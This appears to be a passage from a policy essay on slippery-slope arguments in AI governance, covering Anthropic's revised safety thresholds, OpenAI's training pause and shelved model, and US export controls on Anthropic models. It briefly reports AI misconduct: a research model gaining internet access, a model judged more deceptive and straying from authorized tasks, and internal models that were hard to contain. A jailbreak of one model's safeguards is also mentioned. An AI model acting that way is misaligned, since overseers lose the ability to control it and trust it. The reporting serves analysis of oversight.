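However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the company redacted them along with other evidence. In the filing, Anthropic did not name the models it had in mind or say how much faster it expected progress to become. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, so a reader who followed its safety pages but not its financial filings could have missed the news.

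### What the company now has to do

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical work on its AI systems and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans to regularly assess its models' behavior, run ambitious security research projects, and have internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty program. Its Risk Reports must describe progress on all of this, and at least one independent expert must review them. Some of the work began long before November. In April, the company reported that it had launched the security projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

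The old wording demanded more, at least on paper.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for safety | A case that the company has dealt with the risks from misaligned models | Risk Reports, with outside review |
| Security of the weights | Protection against theft by hostile states | Research projects that aim at this level |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No general promise to pause |

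The old exception for cases where rivals were careless might have excused Anthropic from some of this. The company still recommends that every developer at this threshold protect its models even from malicious employees, including the chief executive, but it does not commit to doing so alone. Eighteen months earlier, it had dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its own security standard.

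It is also unclear how much of the current policy applies yet. The detailed rules for outside review require that reviewers see nearly everything and have no financial interest in the company. These rules cover significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the AI research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its existing models has, it could argue that the rules do not apply. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could close this gap, because version 3.2 gave it the power to request a review at any time.

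### Whether one change led to the next

Suppose step A is the March 2025 split into two levels, and outcome B is a threshold that moves away as models approach it. B would probably have happened without the split, because Anthropic's models were improving quickly, its staff were already discussing something like version 3.0, and any threshold set at an entry-level researcher's ability would have become hard to apply by early 2026. But the split made B easier in one respect, because Anthropic could delete the lower level and still say it had a threshold for AI research.

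There is more evidence that the later revisions were connected, with each rewording exposing the next question. Anthropic said it made version 3.1 because readers had found the wording of version 3.0 ambiguous, and version 3.4 because further problems had come up in discussion. The company called the April changes mostly clarifications, but its changelog acknowledged that some were substantive. Defining something difficult often takes several revisions, so these are weak evidence that the company was seeking more latitude.

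Restoring the lower level has also become harder. In early 2025, Anthropic could have kept it without immediate consequences. If the company restored it now, its strongest models might already be above that level, and the company would then have to make the affirmative case immediately. Of the four tests, this one most strongly supports the existence of a slippery slope.

OpenAI's framework also had two levels for AI self-improvement, and the company did not remove the lower one when its models improved. But OpenAI is now rewriting the whole framework, and Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research, so neither company has had to make the same choice publicly.

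Anthropic declared the threshold met eight months after version 3.0, so critics who expected the threshold to keep moving forever would have been wrong. Karnofsky had argued that the company would judge its models more honestly if an honest answer no longer forced it to stop, and he could cite the declaration as proof. His opponents can cite it too, since Anthropic admitted reaching the threshold only once doing so no longer forced it to stop. METR's review five days earlier and the legal risk of misleading investors may explain the declaration better than either theory.

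### A pause and a canceled release

The best evidence that a company can still stop comes from OpenAI, which paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that it now trains such models without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

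That month, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

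These decisions count against the loss of control premise in Walton's scheme. OpenAI had commercial reasons to continue and a long record of releasing one model after another, but it could still turn back, and did so twice within a few weeks.

Neither stop caused a long delay, though. The pause lasted 11 days, about a quarter of the six weeks that Amodei considers substantial in a race between leading companies. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1, came out in November, so withholding GPT-6.1 may have delayed OpenAI by about a month. Nobody yet knows what OpenAI would do if the successor failed the same tests.

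A capability threshold does not seem to have caused either decision. OpenAI paused because of an incident and withheld GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, whereas its framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. A company can therefore act with restraint even when its thresholds have little effect or it moves them. Anthropic's pause on general releases is another example.

### Fears about unreleased models

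On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found in tests that these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop.

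If dangerous behavior had come to seem normal inside these companies, as O-ring damage did at NASA, so many people would probably not be alarmed. But we can't predict from their alarm what executives will do. Roger Boisjoly warned about the O-rings, and Challenger was launched anyway. Also, "many" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

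The report also described a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do little about outcome B if B is AI taking over AI research without adequate oversight. A developer could withhold every new model from its customers while relying on those models more and more for its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's policy covers internal models. If the company concludes that one poses significantly more risk than any it has analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it may keep using the model in the meantime.

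### Which promises the companies kept

The companies mostly kept the promises that were practical to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI had biological classifiers ready when they needed them, and could release their models on time with the classifiers switched on. Companies changed the promises that nobody yet knew how to keep, such as protecting model weights from a hostile state, or that depended on a test nobody trusted.

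The burden of keeping each promise could alone explain this pattern, without any slippery slope. A company would keep promises when they were easy to keep and revise them when they became burdensome, regardless of its earlier revisions. The sequence at Anthropic also fits a cost-lowering slope, in which each revision made the next easier to explain, and a shifting baseline, in which each model looked like a modest step from the last. It fits honest learning too, because the company found that its tests were worse than it had hoped.

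These explanations lead to different predictions. If the explanation is cost, Anthropic should strengthen its promises when better security becomes affordable. If the company is learning, it should add a new lower threshold for AI research once it has a test it trusts. If it is on a slippery slope, it should keep loosening its requirements even where meeting them would cost little, and its staff should defend new changes by pointing to old ones. So far, there is little sign of a slippery slope in biology, where the company has kept its safeguards for more than a year.

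In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed, he expects the company to act as if it had. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 fits the second prediction. Anthropic's November announcement fits the first less well, because the company accepted that it had met the threshold instead of moving it again. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honor thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

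A handful of crossings is too few to establish whether there is a slope. Suppose a company weakens a requirement at one crossing in five without a slope, and at two in five with one. The chance of seeing exactly one weakening in five crossings is then 41 percent without a slope and 26 percent with one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 61 percent confident that there is no slope. With two weakenings, they should instead be about 63 percent confident that there is one, so the answer could depend on whether the security amendment counts as a weakening.

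Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the five crossings are independent. They come from a few companies that hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and respond to the same competitors. The companies also chose what to publish about them, so if a developer had quietly decided that an awkward test result did not count, its model would not be on the list.

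## Slopes that run toward more restriction

Opponents of AI regulation also make slippery slope arguments, but the outcome they fear is too much control. They might argue that requiring developers of the largest models to share their test results with the government could lead to a system in which nobody may release a model, or even train one, without official permission.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from companies because it has the power to block their revenue. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models say, as the Chinese government already does. Unlike many slippery slope arguments, this one includes a reason why the first step would lead to later ones.

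### How a mild ban can become a harsh one

Volokh describes a different cause in *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. Suppose marijuana is legal, and voters can keep it legal, ban it with lenient enforcement, or ban it with harsh enforcement, including intrusive searches and strict penalties. Any change needs 55 percent of the vote.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
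|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Lenient ban | Harsh ban |
| 20% | Legal | Harsh ban | Lenient ban |
| 20% | Lenient ban | Legal | Harsh ban |
| 10% | Lenient ban | Harsh ban | Legal |
| 10% | Harsh ban | Legal | Lenient ban |
| 30% | Harsh ban | Lenient ban | Legal |

At first, a harsh ban fails because only 50 percent prefer it to legal marijuana. A lenient ban passes with 60 percent. Once it is in force, a harsh ban also passes with 60 percent, because the 20 percent in the second row now vote for it. They would rather have no ban, but they think a law that people openly flout is worse than a strict one. Only 50 percent would vote to make marijuana legal again, so the harsh ban stays. As with the street cameras, nobody has changed their mind, and the slide comes from multi-peaked preferences.

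Volokh's historical example is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it became law because he thought a national ban on alcohol would be hard to enforce. Later, as chief justice, he was willing to uphold harsh ways of enforcing it, including wiretaps without a warrant.

Pressure for enforcement can also grow over time. A ban drives out the most law-abiding sellers, so voters have less sympathy for those who remain. Politicians whose law is failing would often rather call for more enforcement than admit a mistake. But people can still reverse a ban. The United States repealed Prohibition after 13 years, and many states have since legalized marijuana.

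### A compute limit that has to keep falling

A limit on the computation used to train a model may be especially prone to this kind of slope, because it gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, then in two years it will take:

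10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

A rule meant to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower its limit 36-fold. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years. A rule that at first covered a handful of companies would then have to cover startups and universities.

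The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate the effects of better algorithms and bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues had to know how much extra computation improves a model when nothing else changes. They had enough data for only three families of models, and across these the yearly gain ranged from nothing to 50-fold. At 50-fold a year, the capability would need only 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations after two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

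Some people who design strict rules expect them to widen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of computing under surveillance must either grow over time or be large from the start. A government could instead try to stop better algorithms from spreading. Some policymakers have suggested classifying AI research, as American law does with sensitive nuclear research, but this could mean forbidding researchers to publish their work.

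Someone who opposed the original limit might later support these measures. If small groups train dangerous models while large, careful companies obey the limit, she may decide that a limit with loopholes is worse than either a strict one or none. The comparison with marijuana is imperfect, though, because a group that stays below the limit is not breaking the law and so is less likely to provoke the anger that Volokh describes. Lawmakers could also admit from the start that a limit only delays the danger, and let it expire once people have built better defenses.

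Regulators have a reason to raise compute thresholds that target the leading companies rather than a particular capability, because the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for two years, a threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and kept pace with the largest runs would rise to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That is about 900 times higher than a threshold that was lowered as the dangerous capability came to require less computation. A critic therefore has to know what a threshold is for to predict which way it will move.

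California's AI transparency law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that more developers could cross the compute threshold over time. To prevent this "scope creep", the state's technology department must review the definitions every year. The review is meant to keep them applying to developers at the frontier, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department can only recommend changes, so it cannot widen the law on its own.

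### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture, thinks a fixed compute threshold will end up covering companies it was never meant for. In October 2026, he responded to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which treated models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

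In late November, Sacks added that the threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models and that rich companies could afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, and outside estimates may be too high, so the real gap could be smaller.

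His prediction has a plausible mechanism, but cheaper hardware alone would bring it about slowly. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year for the same price, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes nearly nine years to become ten times cheaper. Most of the spread would have to come from companies spending more. A minimum revenue like California's would exempt small startups however cheap computing became.

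That minimum would also help to test the accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic may gain from a rule that is needed anyway, but the accusation would be more convincing if Anthropic opposed an exemption for small rivals.

Sacks would prefer product liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their products do, to an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has no threshold that officials could lower. But a company can pay only what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would do many times that much damage.

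### From a voluntary framework to export controls

Events in the United States in 2026 closely resembled the slope that opponents of regulation fear. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration had promised not to interfere with the industry but briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

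On June 2, President Trump signed a milder order, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* said that nothing in the section on the framework authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A June 8 commentary in Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop any attempt to impose one without support in existing law.

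Four days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

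OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but on June 26 it released them to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said government control over who gets access should not become the norm. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

Anthropic's models returned on July 1. In exchange, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

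Policy analyst Adam Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in Lawfare in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it.

### Whether the order led to the controls

One possible slope runs from the June order (step A) to the use of export controls ten days later (outcome B). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the connection as proven. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program was really compulsory, and wrote in late June that events had confirmed this.

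The evidence fits a common cause better than a slope from the order to the export controls. Mythos had alarmed officials in April, and they had considered licensing before they settled on the order. They also did not need the order's authority to impose the controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on regulations under a 2018 law. The department had already used the same kind of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so Anthropic could not have defied it in June. The government had also been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. By the counterfactual test, the order probably did little to make the export controls more likely.

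Something like an enforcement-need slope may still have led to the controls. A senior official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials who had just disclaimed any power to license models became willing to coerce a company when it refused a request. But they could have made the same request, and reacted to the refusal in the same way, even if Trump had never signed the order.

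The case that the export controls led to OpenAI's limited release is stronger. On June 15, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models. Eleven days later, OpenAI accepted a restriction without a public order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw this as the answer to whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, but a company is less free to refuse the government just after watching it shut down a competitor's best product. The June order may also have influenced the form of the release, since it had proposed that developers and the government choose trusted partners together.

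The controls lasted 19 days, but Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models may last much longer. Other companies also now know what can happen if they refuse.

Some people think the slope started with Anthropic. After the shutdown, the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", and the policy analyst Adam Thierer said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, though under a clear and fair process set by law. Its warnings may have changed officials' attitudes, but a model that was very good at hacking would have changed them too, whatever its developer said.

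Refusing light regulation did not prevent heavy intervention either. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Biden's 2023 order imposed fairly small duties on AI and cloud companies, and it had not led to government control over releases by the time Trump repealed it. This comparison is weak because models were much less dangerous then. But when an alarming model did arrive, officials had no settled procedure, which probably made an improvised response more likely.

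### Good first steps that people block out of fear

People who fear a slippery slope can block a first step that most people would welcome, even if the slope is not real. Volokh calls this slippery slope inefficiency.

Suppose 35 of 100 legislators want both a reporting rule for AI developers and a licensing system, 30 want only the reporting rule, and 35 want neither. If they all voted on the reporting rule's merits, it would pass 65 to 35. But if 20 of the legislators who want only the reporting rule vote against it because they fear it will lead to licensing, it gets 45 votes and fails. Sacks's response to Anthropic's bill follows this pattern. He saw merit in some of its ideas but feared how far the bill would spread.

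The fear that a modest restriction will lead to a larger one can be reasonable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* gives the example of gun owners who think registration might help solve some crimes without burdening them much. Because the benefits seem modest, even a small chance that registration will make confiscation easier may be enough reason for them to oppose it.

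AI developers face a similar problem with their own thresholds. Here A is an honest statement that a model has become dangerous, and B is a pause that could last for years. Karnofsky's insider account of Anthropic's old policy describes the fear that A would lead to B, since everyone knew how severe the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed could be. Most of the staff might have wanted an accurate warning if it would not have led to a pause.

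The Fable shutdown gives companies another reason to withhold information. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government's testing center if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, and recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

### Firm limits on the next step

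Volokh's solution is to make B harder to adopt before asking people to accept A. If a constitution protects the right to own a gun, gun owners who trust the courts have less to fear from registration. Volokh therefore thinks such rights can enable regulation as well as hinder it. In the 100-legislator example, a guarantee that won back 10 of the 20 worried legislators would give the reporting rule 55 votes.

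The guarantee has to be credible, though. The June order's sentence about licensing offered little protection because it limited only what that section authorized, not the government's older powers, and a president can revoke an order at any time. A guarantee in a statute would be harder to remove. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model already in use, send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and let the suspension expire after 30 days unless they have new evidence. These rules would have given Anthropic something to appeal against, though they would not have prevented the Fable shutdown.

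California's law suggests that firm limits can win over skeptics. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, which favors free markets, has doubts about how the law defines a frontier model but thinks the law works because it is narrow.

Limits on the government's power can also drive away people who want stronger regulation. Under the bill Anthropic circulated in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This might reassure people who fear arbitrary shutdowns, but safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised revisions (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A guarantee can even start a slippery slope of its own. Volokh warns that a constitutional right may change attitudes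 until judges or voters undo the first step, A, as well.

If lawmakers guarantee that a compute cap will never fall below a certain level, it is possible to estimate how long the cap could keep working. Suppose they cap training at just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to prevent a dangerous capability, and promise small developers that the cap will never fall below 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers will be able to reach the capability with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 15 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or about 25 months if they improve threefold. The promise might still be worth making if the cap could not pass without it, but lawmakers would need another defense ready by then.
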